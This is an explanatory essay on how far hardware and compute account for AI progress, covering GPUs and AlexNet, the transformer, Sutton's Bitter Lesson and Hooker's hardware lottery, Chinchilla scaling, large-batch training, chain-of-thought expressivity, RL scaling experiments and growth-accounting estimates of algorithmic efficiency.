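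AlexNet had much more influence than the MNIST result, but it is weaker evidence about hardware because several things had changed within a few years. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, supplied more than a million labelled photographs. Entrants in 2010 and 2011 had them too, so the dataset alone didn't produce the jump in accuracy in 2012. AlexNet also used newer training techniques, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Even with a GPU, a network that large would probably have memorised a dataset of only a few thousand photographs and done poorly on new ones, and training it on a million with only a CPU would have been impractically slow.

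The objection about training techniques is strong for AlexNet, but it doesn't apply equally to every technique. In 2006, Hinton and a colleague revived interest in deep networks by pre-training them on unlabelled data, and for a few years pre-training seemed to be what deep networks had lacked. Then Cireşan and colleagues beat the pre-trained networks on MNIST without it. At least on that task, extra compute could replace pre-training.

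### A method designed for parallel hardware

The early GPU experiments adapted existing methods to new hardware, whereas the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was parallel from the start. Earlier language models were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text in order and update a running summary after each word. The summary for word 500 depends on the summary for word 499, so a network can't calculate both at once. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and extra processors can't remove the need to calculate the summaries in order.

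Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, got rid of the running summary. In their design, every word has a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers that the model calculates. The model compares a word's query with the keys of all the words to decide how much each of them matters to it. It then takes an average of their values, weighted by those results. For the whole text at once, the calculation is:

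attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) × *V*

The matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and ᵀ swaps *K*'s rows and columns. The number *d*ₖ is the length of each key, and dividing by its square root keeps the comparisons from growing too large. The softmax function turns each word's comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. The main operations are two matrix multiplications. Another form of attention needs a similar amount of computation in theory, but the one Vaswani and colleagues used ran much faster in practice because programmers had already heavily optimised matrix multiplication for the available hardware.

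However, comparing every word with every other can take more arithmetic. For a text of *n* words, with *d* numbers representing each word, an attention layer needs roughly *n*² × *d* operations and a recurrent layer needs roughly *n* × *d*². If *d* is 512, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-word text and about ten times as much for a 5,000-word text. But the recurrent layer needs 5,000 successive steps for the longer text, while attention needs only a fixed number, so with enough processors attention can finish first despite doing more arithmetic.

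Vaswani and colleagues trained their large model on eight GPUs for three and a half days. On English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several models, scored 26.4 and took more than three times as many calculations to train.

Parallelism explains only part of this gain. Some convolutional translation systems could already process all the words in a text at once. One, ConvS2S, scored 25.2, while the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the training compute. One likely reason is that attention links any two words directly, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to connect distant words. So the transformer was both a better algorithm and a better fit for the hardware, and anyone dividing the credit for AI progress between compute and algorithms has to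 decide where to count it.

A transformer can process a text fully in parallel only when the whole text already exists, as it does in pretraining. Reasoning models generate new text, so they have to produce their steps one after another.

### The Bitter Lesson and the Hardware Lottery

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from this history that general methods that use growing computing power work best in the long run. Computers improve little over a typical research project, so researchers try to raise performance by building in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, and methods based on search or learning overtake the hand-built ones.

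Sutton gives four examples. In chess and Go, programs that searched through huge numbers of moves beat programs built around human strategy, and learning from self-play was also important in Go. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

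These examples fit Sutton's rule, but he chose them knowing how they had turned out, and he doesn't count methods that used enormous compute and still failed. The examples also involve more than compute. Moravec notes that Deep Blue had a large database of openings and endgames and that grandmasters helped tune how it evaluated positions. Sutton himself mentions the huge training sets behind modern speech recognition.

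His conclusion resembles part of the robotics explanation. He says that space, objects and other minds are endlessly complex, so programmers should build systems that can discover this complexity themselves. But his evidence comes from games, speech and images, and he doesn't mention robots. If he is right, researchers could have come to prefer learning over hand-written rules without help from robotics.

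Hooker is less confident that the best methods win. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers wrote explicit rules for reasoning, which suited the computers and programming languages of the time. Neural networks suited them poorly and succeeded later, when GPUs arrived. Capsule networks, an alternative design for vision, run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and other chips specialised for matrix multiplication. They might have done better with different chips, but Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on other hardware.

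*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper on the history of language research, points out that researchers can also shape hardware design, and that software that needs a certain kind of chip creates a market for it. Hooker observes that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies prefer to design for methods that already have customers. Once neural networks were profitable, chipmakers built processors specifically for them. Since then, better hardware has been partly a result of progress in AI, so a graph of the two rising together can't show which is causing the other.

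### Hooker's case against relying on scale

In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) describes her main evidence. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion connections, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many connections. Hooker finds the same pattern across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. She also argues that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size and training to its performance, reliably predict only how well it does at its pretraining task, not how useful it will be.

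These examples show that newer small models can beat older large ones, which is strong evidence for better methods and data. But they don't show that making a model larger has stopped helping, because they don't compare small and large models built with the same methods. The number of connections is also an imperfect guide to compute, because developers can train a small model on much more text. Hooker has a commercial interest in the question. According to TechCrunch's *Why Cohere's ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race*, she co-founded Adaption Labs on the view that scaling up language models has become inefficient.

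Companies' behaviour lends her view some support. Transformer, a publication about AI, cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI pretrained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor. Defenders of scaling reply that this was temporary, because data centres take time to build and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Even by their account, larger pretraining runs weren't the only source of progress.

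### Why 2012 is easier to explain than 2024

Hardware explains the takeoff around 2012 well because researchers suddenly had much more computing power. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold a decade. At that rate, the 40-fold gain they got from a graphics card would have taken five to eight years. Two years after CUDA made graphics cards easier to program, Raina and colleagues were training much larger networks, and AlexNet followed three years later. The new datasets and techniques also contributed, but they would have been very hard to use without parallel hardware.

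Nothing similar happened to hardware in 2024. By then, AI researchers had been using GPUs for more than a decade and transformers for seven years. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55x a year over four years, while computing power per dollar grew only 1.39x a year. Most of the increase therefore came from spending more. If computing power grew at a steady rate, that growth can't by itself explain the acceleration.

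The hardware explanation therefore needs another premise, such as a threshold above which reasoning training started to work. Such a threshold has a precedent. Before 2010, plain deep networks seemed to do no better than shallow ones, and many researchers blamed the method. Cireşan and colleagues showed that the networks mostly needed more training.

The precedent is imperfect, however. GPUs helped neural networks in 2010 because the calculations could run in parallel, but reasoning training is less parallel than pretraining because the model produces its answers step by step. A threshold in 2024 would therefore reflect more capable underlying models more than a better fit between method and chip. Researchers have to try the same training method at several scales to find out whether such a threshold exists and where it lies.

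## Controlled experiments: what additional compute does

Researchers have tested pretraining at many scales, using hundreds of models, and the results fit a smooth curve. They have run far fewer such experiments on RL, and the first large one appeared in October 2025, a year after the first reasoning models.

### How loss falls as models and datasets grow

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the token that came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln(*p*). Researchers average this loss over a long text, and a lower average means better predictions. A loss of 2.58 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token, and a loss of 1.91 to about 15%.

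In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after a model they built. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it as:

loss = 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28 + 1.69

*N* is the number of parameters, which are mostly the strengths of the model's connections, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The first term is the penalty for a small model and the second is the penalty for too little text. The last term would remain even with an infinitely large model and dataset, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP.

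The table below applies the formula to three made-up models. Each model has ten times the parameters and ten times the text of the one above it, so it takes 100 times the compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.13 |
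| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.074 | 0.148 | 1.91 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.45 and the second by 0.22. A third would lower it by 0.11. Increasing only the model's size or only the amount of training text lowers the loss even less. The 1-billion-parameter model's loss could never fall below 2.04, however much text it trained on.

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that with ten times the compute, developers should increase both model size and training text about 3.2-fold, keeping the ratio at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A 2020 formula had put most of the extra compute into bigger models, recommending a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. By the 2022 standard, most large models of the time had trained on far too little text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

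Later work has kept the shape of the curve but revised its details. Gundlach and colleagues list refits in which the last term ranges from 1.68 to 2.01, partly because some text is harder to predict than other text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in one of the original fitting methods. Developers have moved away from 20 tokens per parameter because that ratio minimises the cost of training without counting the cost of running the model. The formula gives a loss of 2.00 for a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is slightly worse than the largest model in the table, but the smaller model costs about a tenth as much to run. Patel and Han (2026) estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that some frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the Chinchilla amount of text, because low running costs matter so much for RL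 and for serving customers.

In this formula, with the best balance of size and data, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69, at any scale. So if compute grew at a steady rate, there would be no reason to expect pretraining loss to suddenly fall faster. Usefulness can still jump while loss falls smoothly, because small gains in reliability multiply over the steps of a long solution.

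### How far training can spread across processors

Extra compute helps only if developers can use it in a reasonable time. Training updates happen in order, so the main way to use more processors is to process a larger batch of examples at once in each update. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) works out when larger batches stop helping.

The gradient is the direction in which an update should adjust the parameters, and a batch gives only an estimate of it. Larger batches improve the estimate with diminishing returns, much as going from 10 to 100 respondents improves an opinion poll a great deal but going from 100,000 to 200,000 barely changes the result. McCandlish and colleagues define the noise scale as the batch size at which the noise in the estimate is about as large as the gradient itself. A batch of that size gives half the improvement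 per update of an infinitely large batch. A batch a tenth of that size gives 9%, and one ten times that size gives 91%.

Over a whole training run, this leads to a trade-off between time and compute:

(*S* / *S*min − 1) × (*E* / *E*min − 1) = 1

*S* is the number of updates needed to reach a given performance, and *E* is the number of examples processed in those updates. *S*min is the fewest updates needed with very large batches, and *E*min is the fewest examples needed with very small ones. The critical batch size is *E*min / *S*min.

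Suppose *S*min is 10,000 updates and *E*min is 10 million examples, so the critical batch size is 1,000. If the developers use twice the minimum of both, each bracket equals 2 − 1 = 1 and their product is 1, as the equation requires. The run then takes 20,000 updates and 20 million examples, which is 1,000 examples per update, exactly the critical size. Other batch sizes give:

| Batch size | Updates | Examples processed |
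| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Increasing the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the number of updates by more than 80% and less than doubles the compute. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts updates by only another 45% and takes 5.5 times the compute.

McCandlish and colleagues admit that their derivation rests on unfounded assumptions, so the evidence for it comes from tests. Across eight kinds of task, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of examples for recognising photographs to millions for an RL agent that played the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also grew during training as the models improved, so better models can use more processors at once.

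Recent measurements on language models show that the limit is high and rises with the amount of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule, fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. The rule gives about 1.1 million tokens per batch for a run of 10 billion tokens and about 10 million for a run of a trillion. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested larger batches directly, using 10.4 billion training tokens. Enlarging the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens cut the number of successive updates from about 40,000 to about 5,000 and changed the best achievable loss by no more than 0.004.

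Under the 2024 rule, a run with 100 times as much text can use batches about nine times as large, but it needs about eleven times as many updates. Adding processors therefore can't handle all the extra training in parallel, although processors can also share the extra work that bigger models create within each update. The rule has no threshold at which parallel training suddenly becomes possible, so it doesn't explain a speed-up in 2024 in particular.

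### Why a transformer needs to write out its steps

A transformer can process all the words of a text at once, but this limits how much calculation it can do in sequence. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) describes this limit mathematically. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it has 100, information passes through 100 successive stages before the next token comes out, whether the input is ten words long or ten thousand. A longer input adds calculations that run in parallel, but it doesn't add successive stages.

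Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a circuit of simple gates, which count how many of their inputs are on, can do everything a transformer does in one pass if the transformer's numbers have realistic precision. The circuit's depth stays the same for every input length. Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that no such circuit can exactly solve certain step-by-step problems, such as simulating a finite-state machine, which reads symbols in order and changes its state after each one. Following a ball under one of several cups through a long series of swaps is a problem of this kind.

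The result holds only for long enough inputs, so a large transformer may well follow 20 swaps in a single pass. It also assumes that the model answers immediately, so the proof doesn't apply if the model writes something down and reads it back.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, calculated how much the writing helps. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 100,000 stages in sequence. The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, *n*:

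- **About log *n* steps** (around 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens) add little.
- **About *n* steps** (around 1,000) are enough to simulate any finite-state machine.
- **About *n*² steps** (around a million) are enough to decide whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another.
- **Any polynomial number of steps** lets transformers solve exactly those problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

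These proofs use a slightly idealised transformer. They show that parameters capable of solving the problems exist, but not that training will find them. They do explain why a model could gain from writing out its reasoning without getting larger, and why the reasoning has to be long.

### Many short answers or one long one

A developer with spare inference compute can have a model write one long chain of reasoning or many separate answers. Separate answers suit parallel hardware, since a hundred of them can take little more time than one, but something then has to pick the best. A program can do this if it can check the answers. Otherwise, the usual method is a majority vote, which works if the right answer is the most common one. If the model is right 5% of the time and makes the same mistake 30% of the time, extra votes make that mistake more likely to win.

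In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) identified problems where one long chain of reasoning has an exponential advantage over many short ones. The task is to determine whether two points in a network are connected. A long chain can follow the links one at a time, while short chains stop too early to make useful progress, so taking a vote among them helps little. The team confirmed the advantage in small models trained for the task and in large reasoning models.

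*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result on tasks that require a long series of correct steps. The experiment compared the language model Gemma 3 using the same number of tokens either for a chain of reasoning or for a majority vote among answers produced without reasoning. Voting did slightly better than a single answer but much worse than reasoning.

Results from mathematics contests seem to point the other way. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), parallel sampling with a vote beat sequential sampling for all three models tested on the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong school students. However, "sequential" there means making complete attempts one after another, with the earlier attempts in view, and every attempt in both conditions already contained a long chain of reasoning. *Reasoning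 Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) is a stronger challenge. Its experiments made reasoning models skip their written thinking, sampled several answers at once and kept the best. This could beat a single answer with full thinking and took much less time.

The results are compatible if extra attempts help only when a single attempt has enough successive steps to reach the answer. For the hardware explanation, this means that part of the improvement in reasoning models came from serial computation, which parallel chips don't particularly help. The chips matter more in training, where thousands of attempts can run at the same time.

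### Reinforcement learning at increasing budgets

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) measured what extra compute does in reinforcement learning (RL). The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for the RL of its reasoning model R1-Zero, though the run used newer chips.

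Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. For each update, the model typically made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, and a program marked all 768 attempts. In a standard run on 80 GPUs, 64 generated attempts and 16 calculated the updates. Every 100 updates, the team tested the model on 1,000 problems it had not trained on.

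They began by testing one design choice at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed each component in turn, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. The share of correct answers, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the starting score, and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply it improves. With made-up values of 30% for the starting score, 65% for the ceiling, 4,000 GPU-hours for the midpoint and 2 for *B*, the score is about 48% at 4,000 GPU-hours, 58% at 8,000, 63% at 16,000 and 64% at 32,000. The last doubling uses the most compute and gains about one percentage point.

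The team fitted the curve to the first half of the 100,000-hour run, and the second half closely followed the extrapolation towards a ceiling of 64.5%. The kind of curve used for pretraining, fitted to the same half, predicted an eventual score of 100%.

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one recipe, and several changes moved it:

- More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. The GPUs that write attempts and the GPUs that calculate updates run different software, and small disagreements between them had been disrupting the training.
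- Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score.
- Larger batches also started more slowly and finished higher.
- A much larger model had a far higher ceiling, and it passed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the RL compute.

The arithmetic fix required a better method, not more compute, which supports the rival view that companies simply had to learn how to do this training. The fix mattered less in the finished recipe, where the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without it. The results for long answers and large batches support the hardware explanation, because both look worse until the run is long enough, and a laboratory with only enough compute for short runs would have rejected them.

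The S-shaped curve is steeper in its middle than at its start, but these experiments are weak evidence that this explains the acceleration. Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rose quickly, from their fits. They also began each run with a model that had already been trained on written-out solutions and could solve some of the problems. Their experiments therefore provide much more evidence about where RL levels off than about the point at which it starts to work.

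A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questioned how much the ceiling matters in practice, because most runs with limited compute end long before they reach it. Before that point, a simpler rule, that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fits just as well. Both rules predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for programming and planning. Forecasts for training runs ten or a hundred times as large would go far beyond that range.

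### Innovations that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings from all the changes since the LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together saved a factor of only 7.9. Generous allowances for better data and other changes that the team didn't test brought the total to about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is nearly 300 times as large.

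The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. With each tenfold increase in compute, the transformer removed 19% of its remaining avoidable loss and the LSTM removed 14%. This small difference compounds, so the transformer's advantage more than doubles with every tenfold increase. Extrapolating to the compute of a notable 2023 model suggests that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

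The move to the Chinchilla balance of model size and training data was the other change whose value depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its value, rather than measuring it by experiment, as a factor of 3.7 for 2023. All the remaining changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the factors for all the changes gives about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. A transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the many small refinements since then were worth about the same at every scale tested.

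The total is uncertain because the experiments reach only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure requires extrapolating about 100,000-fold. If the difference between the two rates of improvement were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and another version of this check gives an even wider range. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune large transformers and almost no time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The first version of the paper, which *We run out of data in 2028-2031* quotes, gave a total of 6,930. The revision halved that, but the share from scale-dependent changes fell only from 89% to 88%, which makes the share more trustworthy than the total.

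*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organisation Forethought, uses the earlier version's figures to compare a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency along the actual path of rising compute with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It adds that even the 155-fold figure may overstate what algorithms achieve without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a fixed twofold saving, but two other studies found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with scale.

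Patel and Han also tested datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. They combined public model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained the combinations from scratch. At the small scale of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, while the newest model design reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Patel and Han warn against applying this result to frontier models. Large models can absorb mediocre text more easily, and much of the work on model design served to keep enormous training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

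### Gradual gains, thresholds and dates

The Gundlach results are the best experimental support for the idea that hardware had to reach a certain size before some methods became useful. They show that an invention that helps little on a small computer can help a great deal on a large one. But the transformer's advantage grew gradually in these experiments, with no sudden start. The two changes date from 2017 and 2022, and the study doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

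Even if a new method's advantage is gradual, progress can accelerate when developers adopt it. A company that switched from LSTMs to transformers would get a one-time gain and then improve faster than before, even if its compute kept growing at the usual rate. If reasoning training has the same property, its adoption in 2024 could have accelerated progress.

Nobody has measured whether it does. Forethought thinks it likely, since RL needs some successes to reward and small models' performance levels off far below that of large ones, but it finds no conclusive evidence. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar argument and attributes much of the improvement that made language models good enough for RL to better data. The comparison in the Khatri experiments is between only two models, which differ in design as well as size.

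A proper test would apply the same RL to a family of models that differ only in size and pretraining compute, including some too weak to solve any of the problems. Forethought points out that this is difficult because RL comes last in a long sequence of training stages, each of which can affect the result. It adds that RL probably helps most on tasks unlike those in the training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that benefit.

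Even a clear compute threshold would not show when companies reached it. If they had passed it two years before the first reasoning models, the delay would suggest that the necessary research was missing. If they had only just reached it when those models appeared, the hardware explanation would fit the timing well. Deciding between these explanations requires records of how much compute companies used, and when.

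## Growth accounting: the shares of compute, algorithms, data and money

AI companies publish little about how much compute they use, so researchers estimate it and then calculate how much progress it can explain. The method, growth accounting, comes from economics. Economists measure how fast a country's workforce and stock of machines grew, estimate how much extra output these should have produced, and attribute the rest of the increase in output to better technology. AI researchers likewise subtract the estimated contribution of compute from total progress and call the remainder algorithmic progress. They don't measure the remainder directly, so it also includes the effects of better data, any inputs they overlooked, and errors in their other estimates.

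### How an error ends up in the remainder

Suppose an index of AI capability rises by Δ points in a year while compute grows by a factor of *C*. Let *b* be the number of points that ten times the compute would add if methods stayed the same. Then:

log₁₀(growth in efficiency) = Δ / *b* − log₁₀(*C*)

If the index rises by 15 points in a year and *b* is 10, the year's progress is equivalent to increasing compute by 1.5 powers of ten. Fourfold growth in compute accounts for 0.6 powers of ten, leaving 0.9 for efficiency, which therefore grew about 7.9x. The table shows how this result changes with the two inputs, whose values are all made up.

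| Growth in compute | Points per tenfold compute | Implied growth in efficiency | Compute's share of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 10 | 7.9x | 40% |
| 3x | 10 | 10.5x | 32% |
| 5x | 10 | 6.3x | 47% |
| 4x | 7.5 | 25x | 30% |
| 4x | 15 | 2.5x | 60% |

An error of a quarter in the estimate of compute growth changes the remainder by roughly a quarter. An error in *b* has a much larger effect because *b* affects the exponent, and lowering it by a quarter triples the remainder. The value of *b* is also harder to determine, since companies rarely train a model at several sizes with identical methods and publish the results.

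A measurement error can create a false acceleration only if it changes over time. Until 2024, researchers who counted only pretraining compute missed very little. If RL then grew to use as much compute as pretraining and they left it out, their figure would be half the true total, and the missing factor of two would look like a burst of algorithmic progress.

### Estimates of compute and efficiency

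Epoch AI's long-run figure for growth in frontier training compute is 4.5x a year, as reported in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Redwood expected about 3.5x a year from then on, which it calculated by multiplying growth in spending (2.6x) by growth in the computation each dollar buys (1.35x). Part of the difference comes from training runs getting longer, and companies can't keep lengthening them indefinitely. A company that trains one model for a year also can't use the methods its researchers discover in the meantime to train that model.

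Estimates of efficiency gains vary much more. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about 3x a year in 2024, which is at the low end, while researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put it as high as 16x to 60x.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | Pretraining loss |
| Redwood Research, 2025 | about 4.5x | Practical tasks such as programming |
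| Epoch AI, December 2025 | about 6x (range 1x to 50x) | Benchmark scores |
| Essay in Epoch AI's newsletter | about 10x (range 2x to 50x) | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI researchers | 16x to 60x | Catching up with a level already reached |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Pretraining loss leaves out RL and other work that makes a model more useful without improving its predictions. Redwood Research's estimate includes a best guess at the gains from that work. Catch-up rates overstate how fast efficiency improves at the frontier, because a developer that is behind can distil a better model and the leader has no better model to copy. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the training compute.

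The statistical methods add more uncertainty. One approach is to choose a benchmark score and record the least compute any model needed to reach it each year. If that amount falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, efficiency grew tenfold. But usually only a few models reach any given score, and Epoch AI notes that this approach has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000x a year. The other approach fits one equation to many models at once. One such study assumed that every company was equally efficient at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated rate by up to a factor of nine. Published estimates for pretraining range from 1.1x to 300x a year.

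A simpler check is to compare an old and a new model trained with similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI infers a gain of 2x to 5x a year from such comparisons. A single benchmark can mislead, though, especially one that developers have had years to prepare for.

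If compute grows 4.5x a year and efficiency 10x, efficiency accounts for about 60% of progress on a logarithmic scale. The essay's range of 2x to 50x for efficiency growth puts that share between 32% and 72%. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80% for algorithmic progress, with more compute and more spending on data making up the rest. The usual figures therefore don't show whether compute or efficiency contributes more.

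### Whether compute grew faster after early 2024

Growth in compute can explain the 2024 speed-up by itself only if it quickened at about that time. The models released that year suggest the reverse. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) describes a year in which smaller models overtook larger ones. Google said its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its previous best. Anthropic said its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks. Bloomberg and The Information reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were all disappointed with their latest large training runs.

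By May 2025, Redwood Research could identify few models that had clearly used much more compute than GPT-4. They included xAI's Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

Part of the reason was a shortage of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, each roughly 100 times as large as the last. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have had to use around half of them for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires tenfold growth in capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic.

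Companies had also found better uses for their compute. OpenAI reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Redwood Research guesses that o3's RL took about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. If o3's underlying model also took about that much, total training compute only doubled in the two years between GPT-4 and o3, or grew about 1.4x a year. RL compute grew far faster because it started from almost nothing. Moving compute to a more productive use can therefore speed up progress even when the total grows slowly. The extra gain shrinks once another chip-hour of RL improves the model no more than one of pretraining.

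These figures undercount compute. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research company quoted by Understanding AI, Anthropic trained a large Claude 3.5 Opus but didn't release it, and instead used it to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Counting only Sonnet's own training run would overstate its efficiency, because part of its improvement came from compute spent on Opus. Figures for final training runs also leave out experiments, which use a lot of compute and help researchers find better methods. A company's total compute could therefore have grown quickly while its released models barely grew.

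The difference in timing between companies is harder to explain with compute. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI scores by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and METR's investigation ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of that later speed-up. If better chips or cheaper computing had caused the 2024 change, Anthropic should have sped up too, since it could also buy them. OpenAI alone may have started adding compute faster, but its released models don't show this.

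### What the pretraining-loss histories add

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's pretrained models predict a collection of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity, or average loss per token, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a 2026 model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Code is more predictable than ordinary writing, so these losses aren't comparable with those from the Chinchilla formula.

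The figures are valuable because they separate pretraining from everything that comes after it. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. OpenAI says that writing out reasoning also doesn't lower pretraining loss, although it makes models far more capable.

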